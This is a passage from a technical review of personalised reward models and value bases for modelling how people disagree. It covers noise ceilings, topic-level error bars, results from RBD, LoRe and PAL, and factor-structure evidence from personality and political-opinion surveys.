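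When Kim and Lee shuffled the respondents' numbers, so that the model used a stranger's for each prediction, the AUC in the weaker test fell from 0.857 to 0.720. The drop shows that the numbers describe particular people, but it probably overstates the gain from personalisation, because a model with no personal numbers should do better than one with the wrong ones. The remaining 0.720 came largely from information about which questions most people agree with. The full model scored lower than that on entirely new questions, at 0.701, so this score alone doesn't show that the model can predict how individuals will differ on a new question.

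The demographic baseline replaces each rater's weights with weights predicted from attributes such as age, country and education, using only the training topics. It is often not hard to beat. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of methods for modelling disagreement between annotators, reports mixed evidence on whether demographic information improves predictions, and Kim and Lee found that adding it made little difference once the model had learned from a respondent's answers. But if personal weights only match this baseline on a new topic, the basis may have recovered groups that a short questionnaire would have identified. A simple variation gives each rater the weights of another rater from the same demographic group, which keeps what the group shares and removes the rater's individual differences.

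### The noise ceiling

A personalisation gain of five percentage points may be most of the possible gain or very little of it, depending on the noise ceiling. This is the best score any model could reach, given that people don't always give the same answer twice. Xu and Jurgens cite work by Abercrombie and colleagues, who found that annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

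For a choice between two responses, this doesn't put the ceiling at 75%. If a rater gives their usual answer with probability p each time, two of their answers differ with probability

2p(1 − p)

The rate of inconsistency equals 25% when p is about 0.85, so a model that always predicted the usual answer would be right 85% of the time. Raters could also reach 25% by being certain about half the items and tossing a coin for the rest, and then the ceiling would be 75%. An overall rate of inconsistency therefore gives only a range for the ceiling. To narrow that range, researchers would need to ask the same people the same questions again, across enough items to see which ones they answer inconsistently.

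A model without personal weights has a lower accuracy ceiling than a model with them. Suppose that 70% of raters usually prefer the first of two responses, the other 30% usually prefer the second, and everyone gives their usual answer 85% of the time. The first response then receives 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 64% of the recorded choices, which is the highest accuracy a shared model can reach. A perfect personal model would reach 85%. The largest possible gain from personal weights is therefore 21 points, and a gain of five points is about a quarter of that maximum.

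*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) shows how to estimate the shared ceiling when many people judge the same items. It compares each person's rankings with an average of everyone's, once including that person and once leaving them out. Including the person gives an upper bound, because the average contains some of their own noise. Leaving them out gives a lower bound, because an average over a limited number of other people is imprecise. On Community Alignment prompts with only ten raters, the two bounds could be far apart.

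If the score is a correlation, its ceiling is the square root of the reliability. In the earlier example, an average over eight items had a reliability of 0.73, so even perfect knowledge of each rater's true position would correlate with that average at only 0.85. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses this rule, but also accounts for instability in the model's own predictions by taking the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which lowers the ceiling. For a value basis, that adjustment covers the noise in rater weights estimated from a few judgements. If the weights also have a reliability of 0.73, the ceiling falls to 0.73.

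*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) instead treats the reliability itself as the upper limit on the correlation, which is too low because a perfect model would exceed it. The study usefully distinguishes this limit, which applies to predictions of the average rating, from the agreement between a typical person and everybody else. A model can pass the second standard just by being closer to the consensus than most people are.

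Both of these papers calculate reliability from ratings averaged over people. This suits a model of what people share but is wrong for personal weights, because it counts the disagreement that the basis is supposed to predict as noise. The ceiling for personal predictions has to come from each rater's consistency with themselves, measured either on repeated items or between two halves of the items on the held-out topic.

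How good a correlation looks can depend heavily on its ceiling, the highest value that could reasonably be expected. Kim and Lee compared their predictions of public opinion with polls by other organisations. Across questions that the General Social Survey had not asked in the relevant year, the rank correlation was 0.79. When the survey and another poll had asked the same question in the same year, their actual results correlated at only 0.82, so the predictions came close to the ceiling.

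Ceilings and gains both need to be calculated separately for each topic. In the TikTok study, pairs of annotators agreed on 91–95% of items in the clearest topics but on only 56–69% in contested ones such as border control and Islam (some of these figures come from 10 to 20 items). If every item in a topic splits people in the same proportions, 95% agreement between pairs means that about 97% of people give the majority answer, so personal weights can add at most about three points. With 60% agreement, about 72% give the majority answer, and personal weights can add up to about 28 points. A basis could therefore appear to transfer well to border control and badly to a clear-cut topic, even if it captured the same share of the possible gain in both.

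### Error bars that count topics

A test on 22 topics gives 22 observations of how well the basis transfers, however many comparisons each topic contains. Comparisons on one topic tend to succeed or fail together, because they depend on the same axes and often on similar texts. The simplest approach is to compute the personalisation gain for each topic, average the gains, and estimate the standard error from how much they vary.

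If six imaginary topics have gains of 4, 3, 1, 0, −1 and −1 percentage points, the average gain is 1 point, with a standard error of 0.86. With so few topics, the 95% interval runs from about −1.2 to 3.2, so the true average gain could easily be zero. Now imagine that the six topics contain 15,754 comparisons, as many as Eldagla and colleagues held out in PRISM, and that the personal weights reverse one prediction in ten. Treating the comparisons as independent gives a standard error of about 0.25 points, which makes the same average gain appear to be four standard errors above zero.

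Even the interval based on topics is somewhat too narrow, because any two of the six leave-one-topic-out fits share four of their five training topics, and many raters contribute to several topics. Resampling raters and topics separately, as in the pigeonhole bootstrap, accounts for the shared raters. Accounting for the shared training topics would also require refitting the basis on each resample.

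The analyst must also decide whether to count each topic or each comparison equally in the average. Counting comparisons equally gives the most popular topics the most influence, which is appropriate for estimating performance on the conversations people already have. Counting topics equally is better for estimating performance on a new topic, although a few very small topics can make the average noisy. In the example, listing the six gains is more informative than either average because it shows that the basis helped on two topics and made almost no difference on the others.

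## Results from personalised reward models

A basis can't predict disagreement on new topics unless it can do so on familiar ones. Eldagla and colleagues tested familiar topics in Community Alignment and PRISM, and found no reliable gain from personal weights on either dataset. Researchers report large gains for several other methods, but they measured most of those gains on preferences they had simulated or written themselves.

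### Personal weights on familiar topics

The method that Eldagla and colleagues tested, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), fits the basis V, the shared weights w̄ and every rater's deviation δᵤ together. It minimises

average log loss + λ₁‖Vw̄‖² + λ₂ × (average of ‖Vδᵤ‖² over raters)

where λ₁ limits the population direction and λ₂ limits how far raters can depart from it. The settings they chose on validation data were 0.01 and 10. The second was the largest value in their search, so the validation data gave no reason to let raters differ much, although neighbouring settings were almost tied.

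The team took English comparisons from Community Alignment by raters who had made at least 50, and kept 200 of these raters to limit computation. The median rater had 225 comparisons. The team held out 20% of conversation turns for validation and 20% for testing. PRISM has far less data per rater. The team used its published split, which gave 1,029 raters with a median of 15 held-out comparisons each. The embeddings came from Skywork, a pretrained reward model built on Llama 3.1, and Skywork's own scores were the main baseline.

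On Community Alignment, Skywork predicted 64.0% of the held-out choices. With five or more axes, RBD scored 3.0 percentage points higher. LoRe scored 3.2 points lower, after the team had repaired the preprocessing fault in its released code. (They also found that the code had mistaken a column of an internal layer for Skywork's scoring head, and loaded the real head instead.)

LoRe did worse than RBD mostly because it overfit. It got 99.5% of its training comparisons right but only 61% of the test comparisons, while RBD got 72.5% and 67%. With a single axis, which left less room to memorise, LoRe was only 0.4 points below Skywork. The team ran LoRe without its optional penalty, as in the published objective. They call this the most favourable setting for LoRe because the penalty pulls the basis towards Skywork's head. But a basis pulled all the way there would have matched Skywork's 64.0%,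 which is higher than LoRe's 61%, so some penalty should have helped.

RBD's own advantage came from the population direction. When the team set every rater's personal weights δᵤ to zero after fitting, accuracy changed by −0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across ranks and seeds. Elsewhere the paper gives the same figure as the contribution of the personal weights, which would reverse the sign, but either way it is indistinguishable from zero. The strong penalty on personal weights might have caused this, so the team tried nine penalties from 0 to 16. None produced a gain, and with no penalty the personal weights contributed −0.12 points, with a standard deviation of 0.24. More data per rater didn't help either, as there was no gain among the 141 raters with at least 200 comparisons or the 37 with at least 250.

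These standard deviations measure variation between fits and exclude the chance variation in which comparisons landed in the test set. Community Alignment supplied 9,010 test comparisons. If personal weights reversed one prediction in ten, the gain on one split would have a standard error of about 0.33 points, even if the comparisons were independent. The experiment would almost certainly have detected a gain of two points, but it could have missed a gain of half a point.

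New raters should be a more favourable case, because only a few numbers per person remain to be learned. For the 60 people whom the team left out when fitting V and w̄ to 140 others, the results over three seeds were as follows:

| Comparisons per new rater | Population direction alone | With personal weights | Difference (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 (1.3) |
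| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 (1.0) |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 (0.4) |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 (0.3) |

Personal weights never helped, and with very few comparisons they mostly fitted noise. The population direction alone, learned from the first 140 people, beat Skywork by 2.9 points on these 60, so it also generalised to new people.

### Planted-signal controls

A null result like this could mean that the raters' personal preferences don't matter much or that the method can't detect them. Eldagla and colleagues therefore tested RBD on 60 simulated raters whose preferences they knew. Each rater liked some of ten concepts and disliked others, and the simulation produced 14,400 comparisons. The simulated raters disagreed about which response was better for 37% of the distinct response pairs.

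On one split of this data, a single shared direction predicted 52.2% of choices, while a rater's own fitted direction predicted 91.1%. Averaged over four seeds, a rater's own direction beat another rater's by 40 points, compared with about zero on the two real datasets. That near-zero gap adds little evidence beyond the null result above, because RBD's fitted directions for real raters were all close to the population direction, which made them nearly interchangeable.

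Accuracy in the simulation was also a poor guide to the number of dimensions. The raters varied on ten concepts, yet RBD reached 89.0% with one axis and stopped improving by four axes. LoRe scored 50.9% with one axis and 88.8% with two, as expected, because it needs two axes to represent opposite tastes. Good predictions also didn't guarantee that the fitted directions matched the right raters. About half were closer to another rater's true direction than to the correct one.

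The second control used PRISM's real embeddings. The team picked a direction and removed the component along it from each difference between a chosen and a rejected response. They then added a signal of fixed size along that direction, with opposite signs for two groups of raters. The results below are for a randomly chosen direction and 15 comparisons per rater.

| Signal, as a multiple of the median difference | Test accuracy | Rater's own direction | One shared direction | Alignment of the fitted subspace with the signal |
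|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 54.2% | 57.3% | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 82.7% | 87.7% | 57.3% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 82.6% | 89.8% | 53.2% | 0.10 |

Planting differences in confidence or fluency gave almost the same figures. PRISM therefore has enough data per rater for RBD to find a personal preference of this strength. Oddly, in the last column, the strongest signal gave equally good predictions from a subspace that barely lined up with it, a mismatch that a test of accuracy alone would not have revealed.

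However, even the weaker signal was very strong. An embedding difference of 4,096 numbers typically has about 1/64 of its length along a randomly chosen direction, so a signal of half the median length is about 32 times what would occur naturally. The signal also pointed the same way in every comparison a rater made, whereas real people contradict themselves. Testing signals between 0 and 0.5, with some inconsistency added, would show how weak a preference RBD can detect.

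Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that the controls can't rule out weaker preferences, or preferences encoded differently. RBD treats each rater's taste as one fixed direction in Skywork's embedding, which may not suit someone who wants blunt comments on essays and gentle advice about children. Skywork's developers also trained it to give each response the same score for everybody, so its embedding may have lost distinctions that matter only to some people. The directions for "safety" and "values" had a cosine of 0.98, so RBD could hardly represent a rater who cares about one and not the other.

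The null result on PRISM could also be due to the similarity of its responses, which Zhang and colleagues found too alike for standard methods to learn some values well. This explanation is weaker for Community Alignment, where the model drafting the responses was told to make them differ.

*Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports another disappointing result on PRISM. Models fine-tuned with profiles based on people's behaviour were not meaningfully better at predicting preferences than models fine-tuned with stereotyped synthetic profiles, though fine-tuning helped in both cases. The two kinds of profile led to the same label on 87.2% of the training comparisons, which probably explains the similar performance. Because both sets of models used profiles, this result doesn't show that personal information is useless on PRISM.

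### What the stability figures resampled

Eldagla and colleagues also refitted RBD on 941 Community Alignment raters to see how much the population direction moved.

| What changed between fits | What the fits shared | Cosine between population directions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values (10 seeds) | all raters and all training turns | 0.9999 |
| Which turns were used for training (5 splits) | all raters and many of the turns | 0.865 |
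| Raters (halves of 470 and 471) | no raters | 0.372 |

The first figure depends on enough training. After 1,500 steps, the average cosine between seeds was only 0.82, and some pairs were as low as 0.68, which looked like several distinct solutions. After 10,000 steps, these differences had vanished. An analyst who stopped early could have attributed the variation to the items when it came from unfinished training.

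The second comparison is the closest to item resampling but differs in two ways. If each training set is a random 60% of the turns, any two share about 60% of their turns. The split also divides turns within each rater's conversations, so one person's judgement of a supplied prompt can be in the training data while another's judgement of the same prompt is in the test data. A pure item resample would keep or drop the prompt for everyone.

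Splitting the raters also changes many of the items, because raters write their own prompts after the first turn. The directions learned from the two halves had a cosine of only 0.372, but they made almost the same predictions. Their scores correlated at 0.92, and the first half's direction predicted 67.0% of the second half's choices, against 67.2% for the second half's own direction. The shared preference is therefore reproducible as a ranking of responses but not as a specific vector.

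All three figures concern the population direction, so they don't show whether the axes or the subspace would hold on different items. The paper also reports cosines for individual raters' directions, which are almost identical to those for the population direction, and concludes that the personal deviations contain nothing reproducible. But each rater's direction includes the population direction, so the match is weak evidence about the deviations.

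One experiment in the paper did split items, although its purpose was to name the population direction. The team asked a language model to write pairs of responses that differed on one concept, such as confidence, and took the average embedding difference as that concept's direction. The population direction matched 7 of 11 concepts better than random directions did, but all the cosines were below 0.08 in absolute value. The team then tested the stability of six concept directions. Directions from two random halves of one model's text had cosines between 0.85 and 0.99. When a second model wrote text from the same prompts, the average cosine with the first model's directions was only 0.67, and for "repetition" it was −0.25. Both halves in the random split came from the same model, so the split could not show how much the directions depended on that model's writing style. A value basis fitted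 to responses from one model could have the same problem.

The transfer from PRISM to Community Alignment changed both the raters and the items. The population direction fitted on PRISM predicted 63.3% of choices on PRISM, 4.3 points more than Skywork, but it predicted 3.8 points fewer than Skywork on Community Alignment. The directions fitted on the two datasets were almost unrelated as vectors, with a cosine of 0.033, although their scores correlated at 0.61. Some of that correlation probably reflects what both directions share with Skywork, whose scores correlated at 0.63 with the PRISM direction on PRISM and at 0.75 with the Community Alignment direction on Community Alignment.

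### Methods that report gains

Bose and colleagues reported gains for LoRe on three datasets. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents each person as a weighted mixture of a few prototype users. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds a basis from comparisons that aren't labelled by rater. The table gives the main results, with LoRe's averaged over familiar and new raters.

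| Source | Test data | Held out | Personalised | Shared baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | PRISM | half of each rater's interactions | 71.0% | 62.5% |
| Bose and colleagues | Reddit summaries | comparisons | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| Bose and colleagues | PersonalLLM, simulated raters | whole prompts | 93.8% | 86.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | Reddit summaries, preferences set by length | comparisons | 92.8% | 58.9% |
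| Luo and colleagues | five attributes standing in for people | the whole dataset | 90.0% | 71.4% |

The first two papers also tested new raters. None of the three left out a topic while keeping the raters the same.

LoRe's PRISM result is hard to use because of the preprocessing fault. LoRe scored 71.0% on both familiar and new raters, even though it had fewer than four comparisons for each new rater. Every other trained model did worse on new raters than on familiar ones. In hindsight, LoRe's equal scores look suspicious, and they would make sense if it had found a direction that predicted everybody's choices.

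The PersonalLLM result is more useful as a planted-signal control than as evidence about people. Each simulated rater scored responses with a weighted average of ten existing reward models, which is exactly the structure LoRe assumes. The test also compared only the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight responses to each prompt, which makes the choices easier to predict.

The Reddit result comes from 40 human workers who compared summaries of posts. With 150 training comparisons per familiar rater, LoRe beat the shared model by 2.8 points, and the standard deviation of each score was about 1 point. With only 100 comparisons, the gain was 5.6 points. Going from 100 to 150 comparisons raised the shared model's accuracy by 3.7 points and LoRe's by only 0.9, so much of the larger gain may have come from a poorly fitted shared model. The 2.8-point gain is the best evidence in the table that personal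 weights can help with real raters. But it covers a single task type, and a random split of comparisons can put the same post in both the training and test sets.

PAL's Reddit experiment replaced the workers' actual choices with a rule under which a majority always preferred the longer summary and a minority the shorter one. PAL predicted 91.6% of new raters' choices, compared with about 55% for an earlier personalised method. This shows that PAL can place a new person on a known axis from only ten comparisons, but the researchers had chosen that axis.

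Chen and colleagues tested their model, PAL, on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of real choices between generated images. It beat the previous best model even with a single prototype, which gives everyone the same preferences. They suggest that datasets like this one contain little disagreement because strict instructions tell raters what to look for. To create disagreement, they tinted images red or blue and assigned people a favourite colour. PAL then reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a shared model.

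Pick-a-Pic also gives an unusually clear measure of leakage. About 58% of the test comparisons in its second version had appeared in the first version's training or validation data. On those comparisons, PAL scored 79.3% when trained on the first version and 68.7% when trained on the second. The two trained models scored almost the same on the remaining test comparisons, so the overlap raised the score on the repeated ones by about ten points.

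The decomposed reward models of Luo and colleagues are the clearest case of a basis that depends on items. The researchers took 550,000 comparisons from many sources, subtracted each rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's, and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences, z, vary most. The directions depend on the covariance matrix, the average of zzᵀ. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns z into −z, which leaves zzᵀ unchanged, so the axes would be the same if every rater had made the opposite choice. The axes describe how the responses in the collection differ, and people's preferences enter only later, when the method weights the axes.

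Luo and colleagues chose those weights using five examples of an attribute such as humour or scientific rigour, then predicted other judgements on the same attribute. This tests the axes and not the old weights, as re-estimating a person's weights on a new topic does. Randomly generated axes also achieved part of the method's gain over the shared baseline. With one base model, they scored 84.8%, about 70% of the way from the baseline to the method's 90.0%. With a larger base model, the better of two random sets achieved just over a third of the gain.

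### Transfer between task types

*Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses a written summary of each person's preferences instead of numerical weights. A model called AlignXplore+ writes the summary from that person's past choices, and a second language model uses it to predict new choices. In principle, the same summary could work for any task.

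Liu and colleagues tested transfer between dialogue and news reading in both directions. Summaries based on a person's choices between dialogue replies predicted with 74.9% accuracy which of two news articles the person would click, where guessing would give 50%. Summaries from an untrained model reached 57.9%. In reverse, summaries of news reading predicted choices between replies with only 51.1% accuracy. With about 1,000 test cases, the standard error is 1.6 points, so that result is indistinguishable from chance. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the richer information in dialogues.

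The successful transfer is better evidence that interests carry over between similar people than that one person's values carry over between tasks. The news and dialogue datasets have no users in common, so Liu and colleagues paired each news reader with a dialogue user whose history had a similar embedding and kept the 1,000 closest pairs. Each summary was therefore used to predict a different person's clicks. If both histories are full of American politics, a summary that mentions this interest will help to predict political clicks, whatever either person thinks about politics. It would help much less in choosing between two replies on the same subject. The successful transfer even beat the 71.4% that AlignXplore+ achieved in the main news test from readers' own histories, although the matched cases may have been easier.

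*PersRM-R1* reports a much smaller drop in accuracy across genres of writing. Its larger model recognised an author's style 92.3% of the time in genres absent from training (blogs, interviews and chat logs), compared with 93.8% and 94.6% on two standard test sets. But the text in the new genres came from only three authors. The "preferred" text was usually another text by the same author or a lightly reworded copy, so the task was closer to identifying authors than to predicting what anyone values. A much larger general model with no special training scored 93.7% on the new genres.

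*Mirroring Users* (2025) trained simulated users on one group of domains, such as certain categories of Amazon products, and tested them on another. The simulated users predicted behaviour better than the original model in nearly every new domain, but usually worse than a model trained on all the domains. The paper concludes that decision-making patterns transfer. However, most shoppers may share these patterns. Separating shared patterns from personal tastes would require a comparison with a model given no information about who the shopper is.

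*PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised fine-tuning with human and simulated users, has a useful design for this kind of test. Three of its conversation types follow PRISM's, and a fourth, EmotChat, lies outside the training domains. The study uses a statistical model to estimate how much each language model's advantage changes in EmotChat, and so whether people still prefer a personalised model in a new kind of conversation. This does not test whether a basis predicts how people disagree there, since they could like the personalised model for reasons they all share.

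### Whole topics

Of these recent studies, *Prompts to Proxies* (2025) comes closest to holding out whole topics. It builds a small group of language-model respondents whose combined answers imitate those of a population. In one test, the training questions came from two blocks of the World Values Survey (general attitudes, and religion and ethics) and the test questions from a third (political interest and culture). The paper takes the results as evidence that some preference structure transfers across topics, but warns against assuming that a method can infer preferences on a subject its training questions did not cover. Because the method imitates a population's pattern of answers, success would not show that any one person's position had carried over to a new topic.

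*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a system that would depend on learned value dimensions holding on new items and topics. The system would learn a reward basis once, then periodically fit new people's weights on that basis to keep up with changing values. In a demonstration, Freedman fitted simulated raters' weights on one set of questions and tested them on others about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. The fitted weights ranked 86–91% of response pairs in the same order as the true weights. But Freedman had specified the six moral dimensions in advance and used them both to generate the preferences and to fit them, so the basis was guaranteed to suit the test questions.

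Freedman also proves a limit on how far the fitted group can drift from the current population. The limit adds up the errors from estimating weights, sampling people and using out-of-date raters. It represents each person by the closest match that the fixed basis allows, so it leaves out the error when a new issue divides people along a dimension the basis lacks. A held-out-topic test would measure that error.

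Even with a complete basis, a person's weights may change from topic to topic. *EXACT* (2026) analyses the error that results when a system averages all of someone's preferences regardless of topic. Suppose a person's preferences have one centre for essays and another for parenting, a distance r apart, and half of the examples come from each topic. The average lies r/2 from both centres, which leaves a squared error of r²/4 on each topic however many examples the system collects. *EXACT* avoids this by retrieving only the examples most relevant to the current prompt. The proof assumes that the centres are far apart, so it shows how much error such shifts cause but not how common they are. Retrieval also needs relevant examples, which a person has not yet provided for an entirely new topic.

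## Results from questionnaires on personality, politics and language models

The reward-model studies did not settle how much individual axes depend on the items. Questionnaires suit this question better because everyone usually answers every item, so researchers can change the set of items while keeping the people and their answers the same.

### Personality words

Personality psychologists have long disagreed about whether three, five or seven dimensions best describe how people differ. *Effects of Variable Selection on the Factor Structure of Person Descriptors* (Saucier, 1997) tested whether the answer depends on which words a study includes. Saucier collected more than 3,000 English adjectives for describing people, asked judges how often people use each one, and kept 500 of the most familiar. Fifteen graduate students sorted these into types such as dispositions ("stubborn"), temporary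 conditions ("exhausted"), social evaluations ("admirable") and appearance ("tall"). Then 700 adults rated how well each word described them, and 201 students rated someone they knew well.

Saucier fitted between two and ten factors to all 500 words and to three narrower pools. In the two pools built around dispositions, he judged five factors best, and these roughly matched the "Big Five": extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect. In the two wider pools, seven looked better. The two additional factors were attractiveness ("gorgeous", "sexy") and a mixture of insults and rare misfortunes ("evil", "good-for-nothing", "homeless"). Every pool used the same people's ratings, so the difference between five and seven came from the choice of words.

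He also split each pool of words into random halves, fitted factors to each half, and correlated people's scores on the best-matching factors. The table shows the average correlations for the self-ratings.

| Pool of words | 3 factors | 5 factors | 7 factors | 8 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 455, without appearance | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| 252 broad dispositions | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
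| 239 dispositions and temporary conditions | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

In the two wider pools, agreement between the halves does not drop much until the eighth factor, which supports a choice of seven. The case for five in the narrower pools is weaker. Among the 252 broad dispositions, the halves agreed at only 0.59 with five factors and at 0.65 with six. Saucier averaged these figures with the congruence between self-ratings and ratings of acquaintances, but the averages for that pool hardly differ (0.68 for five factors and 0.67 for six). Each correlation also seems to come from a single random split. In the 455-word pool, the correlation fell from 0.79 with three factors to 0.55 with four, then rose to 0.77 with five. Four may be a bad number of factors for those words, or the split may have been unlucky. Repeated splits would be needed to tell which.

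When he split the people in half and kept all the words, agreement followed a similar pattern but was consistently higher. Resampling only the people would therefore overstate how stable the factors were across words. Part of the gap comes from halving the word pool. Adjusting to a full pool with the earlier correction, 2r/(1 + r), raises 0.59 to 0.74 and 0.85 to 0.92.

The three-factor solution hardly changed from one pool to another. People's scores on matching factors correlated at 0.95 or more on average, for both the self-ratings and the acquaintance ratings. These correlations make the solution look somewhat more stable than it is, because the 500-word pool contains the other three, so their factors use many of the same ratings. Scores from the halves, which share no words, correlated at 0.77 to 0.85, which is still good. Saucier notes that studies in nine languages had found much the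 same three factors, which resemble extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness. However, three factors contain less information about each person than a larger set would.

The factor of insults and misfortunes also depended on how he prepared the data. In the main analysis, he standardised each person's ratings to remove differences in how people used the scale. Without that step, the factor disappeared from the seven-factor solution for self-ratings, while the other six stayed almost the same. The factor still appeared in the ratings of acquaintances. The 20 words with the most lopsided self-ratings all had loadings of at least 0.30 on it. Nearly everyone denies being evil or being homeless, so the two words may correlate partly because their ratings are lopsided in the same way.

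### How well a shared axis can predict a new issue

A stable axis may still predict little about an item outside the set. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, estimated how much of Americans' political opinion a single axis can explain. They used a survey in which David Broockman asked 1,137 people about 13 policies in January 2014, then repeated the questions with 513 of them about six weeks later.

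Their model writes the opinion that person i expresses on issue j on occasion t as

yᵢⱼₜ = bⱼwᵢ + vᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₜ

The first term is the person's weight on the shared axis multiplied by the issue's loading, as in a value basis. The second is a stable opinion on this issue that the person's other opinions don't predict. The third is whatever changes between the two occasions, including careless answers. The model treats y as a continuous quantity that determines which answer option the person picks. If the weights have a variance of 1, the axis accounts for a share

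bⱼ² / (bⱼ² + variance of vᵢⱼ + variance of eᵢⱼₜ)

of opinion on issue j. With a single answer per question, v and e would appear only as a sum. Asking twice separates them, because v is the same both times.

| Analysis | Shared axes | Idiosyncratic opinion | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, one axis | 14% | 42% | 45% |
| Everyone, two axes | 24% | about 31% | 45% |
| High political knowledge, one axis | 23% | about 39% | 38% |
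| Low political knowledge, one axis | 12% | about 37% | 51% |

The 95% intervals in the first row extend three to four points either side of the estimates. The idiosyncratic figures in the other rows are what remains after subtracting the other two shares. Roughly one seventh of opinion lies along a shared axis, three sevenths is stable but idiosyncratic, and three sevenths is unstable.

Adding the second axis left instability unchanged, so the ten points it explained had previously been classified as idiosyncratic opinion. The amount classified as idiosyncratic therefore depends on the number of axes, and it must depend on the items too. If a survey contains only one question about immigration, an attitude that would have affected answers to ten immigration questions has no other answers to correlate with, so the model classifies it as idiosyncratic.

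These shares put a limit on transfer. Suppose an analyst knows a person's exact weight and the exact loading of a new issue. The best prediction from one axis then correlates with the opinion the person expresses at √0.14, or 0.37. For a yes-or-no question that divides the public evenly, and with normally distributed opinions, a correlation of ρ gives an accuracy of

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

| What the analyst knows | Correlation | Accuracy |
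|---|---|---|
| Position on one shared axis | 0.37 | 62% |
| Position on two shared axes | 0.49 | 66% |
| The person's earlier answer to the same question | 0.55 | 69% |
| All of the person's stable opinion | 0.74 | 77% |

The last row is the noise ceiling. One perfectly known axis closes less than half the gap between guessing and that ceiling. Asking the person the question once would do better than one or two perfectly known axes. Scores in a real test would be lower than those in the first two rows, because the analyst would have to estimate the weights from a dozen noisy answers and, in the stricter kind of test, guess the loading from the wording.

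Issues differed widely, which the averages don't show. People had stable opinions on immigration and marijuana, but their positions on other issues barely predicted those opinions. Opinions on unions were mostly unstable. A held-out-topic test could fail on all three, but failure on immigration or marijuana would not mean that people had no real views. Re-estimating each person's weight from a few questions on the new topic, as in the earlier example of Ana and parenting, would help with those two issues but do little for unions.

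This method can find stronger axes in some groups. On the issues that Broockman also put to state legislators, Lauderdale and colleagues estimated that one axis accounted for 55% of the variation among legislators and 15% among citizens. The axis also varied with respondents' political knowledge. Attitudes to guns and unions were the best predictors of other opinions for respondents with low knowledge but some of the worst for those with high knowledge, so a single axis fitted to everyone may describe neither group well.

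Lauderdale and colleagues warn that a different sample of issues might change their results substantially. The results also depended on the answer format. When they merged the seven options into three (move policy left, keep it, move it right), the axis's share rose from 14% to 20%, and instability's share fell by the same amount. People were more consistent about the direction of change they wanted than about how far it should go.

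The same three researchers later studied a large panel of British voters. In *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice*, Vivyan, Lauderdale and Hanretty (2025) argue that many voters hold meaningful opinions in combinations that no ideology would predict, and that these opinions affect how they vote. They also find some support for two rival accounts, one in which voters follow an ideology and another in which they lack meaningful opinions on most issues. The effect on voting matters for interpreting the American figures because, if idiosyncratic opinions affect how people vote, they are unlikely to be just a stable quirk in how people fill in surveys.

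### Twelve sets of political statements

Voting advice tools ask people whether they agree with policy statements, then show which parties match their answers. For Belgium's elections in June 2024, researchers built twelve such tools, each with its own list of 25 to 35 statements. In *One-dimensional, multidimensional, or non-dimensional?*, Mongrain and Walgrave (2026) analysed each list separately. Their data covered 348 different statements and more than six million completed sessions.

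The structure was weak in all twelve. In the two most popular tools, the average correlation between two statements, ignoring its sign, was 0.15 and 0.16. The American estimate implies a similar figure, because two issues correlate at 0.14 if one axis explains 14% of the variance in each. The people who chose the statements had tried to bring out ideological divisions, and users of such tools tend to know more about politics than average. A less selective list given to a more typical group of people would probably show even less structure.

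The number of factors varied from two to eight, depending on the list and the method used to choose the number. Averaged over the twelve lists, the Kaiser–Guttman rule gave 6.4 factors and the most conservative method gave 2.9. A high number of factors doesn't mean that opinion has a rich structure. In the Dutch-language general tool, four factors explained about 32% of the variance, and the third and fourth had no recognisable theme. *The Structure of Political Choices* (2021) argues that researchers often confuse weakly connected opinions with opinions organised along many dimensions, and proposes a cross-validation method that measures the two separately.

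Immigration was the exception. It was the most tightly connected topic in nine of the twelve lists, and it dominated the first factor in the Dutch-language general tool. The designers gave major topics such as immigration more statements than minor ones such as housing, which makes an immigration factor larger. But the number of statements can't explain why immigration statements also had the highest average correlation of any topic. In the American survey, by contrast, immigration was the most idiosyncratic issue. The countries differ, but the American survey also had only one question on immigration, so it could not have revealed a factor confined to that topic.

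Mongrain and Walgrave also compared the public with the leaders of Belgium's parties, who answered the same statements. The leaders' answers had average absolute correlations of 0.34 and 0.42 in the two general tools, about two to three times the public's. But only seven leaders answered one list and six the other, and with so few people, even unrelated answers have an average absolute correlation of about 0.34 for seven and 0.37 for six. There is better evidence that leaders' opinions have some structure: pairs of statements that correlated highly among leaders tended to correlate highly among the public too.

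These twelve lists don't cleanly isolate the effect of item choice, because different people used different tools, in two languages. The tools also recorded nothing that would link one person's sessions, so nobody can check whether a person who scores high on the first factor of one list also scores high on the first factor of another. The data support the claim that weak structure is common across many lists, but they don't show that any particular axis carries over from one list to another.

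### Fifty language models

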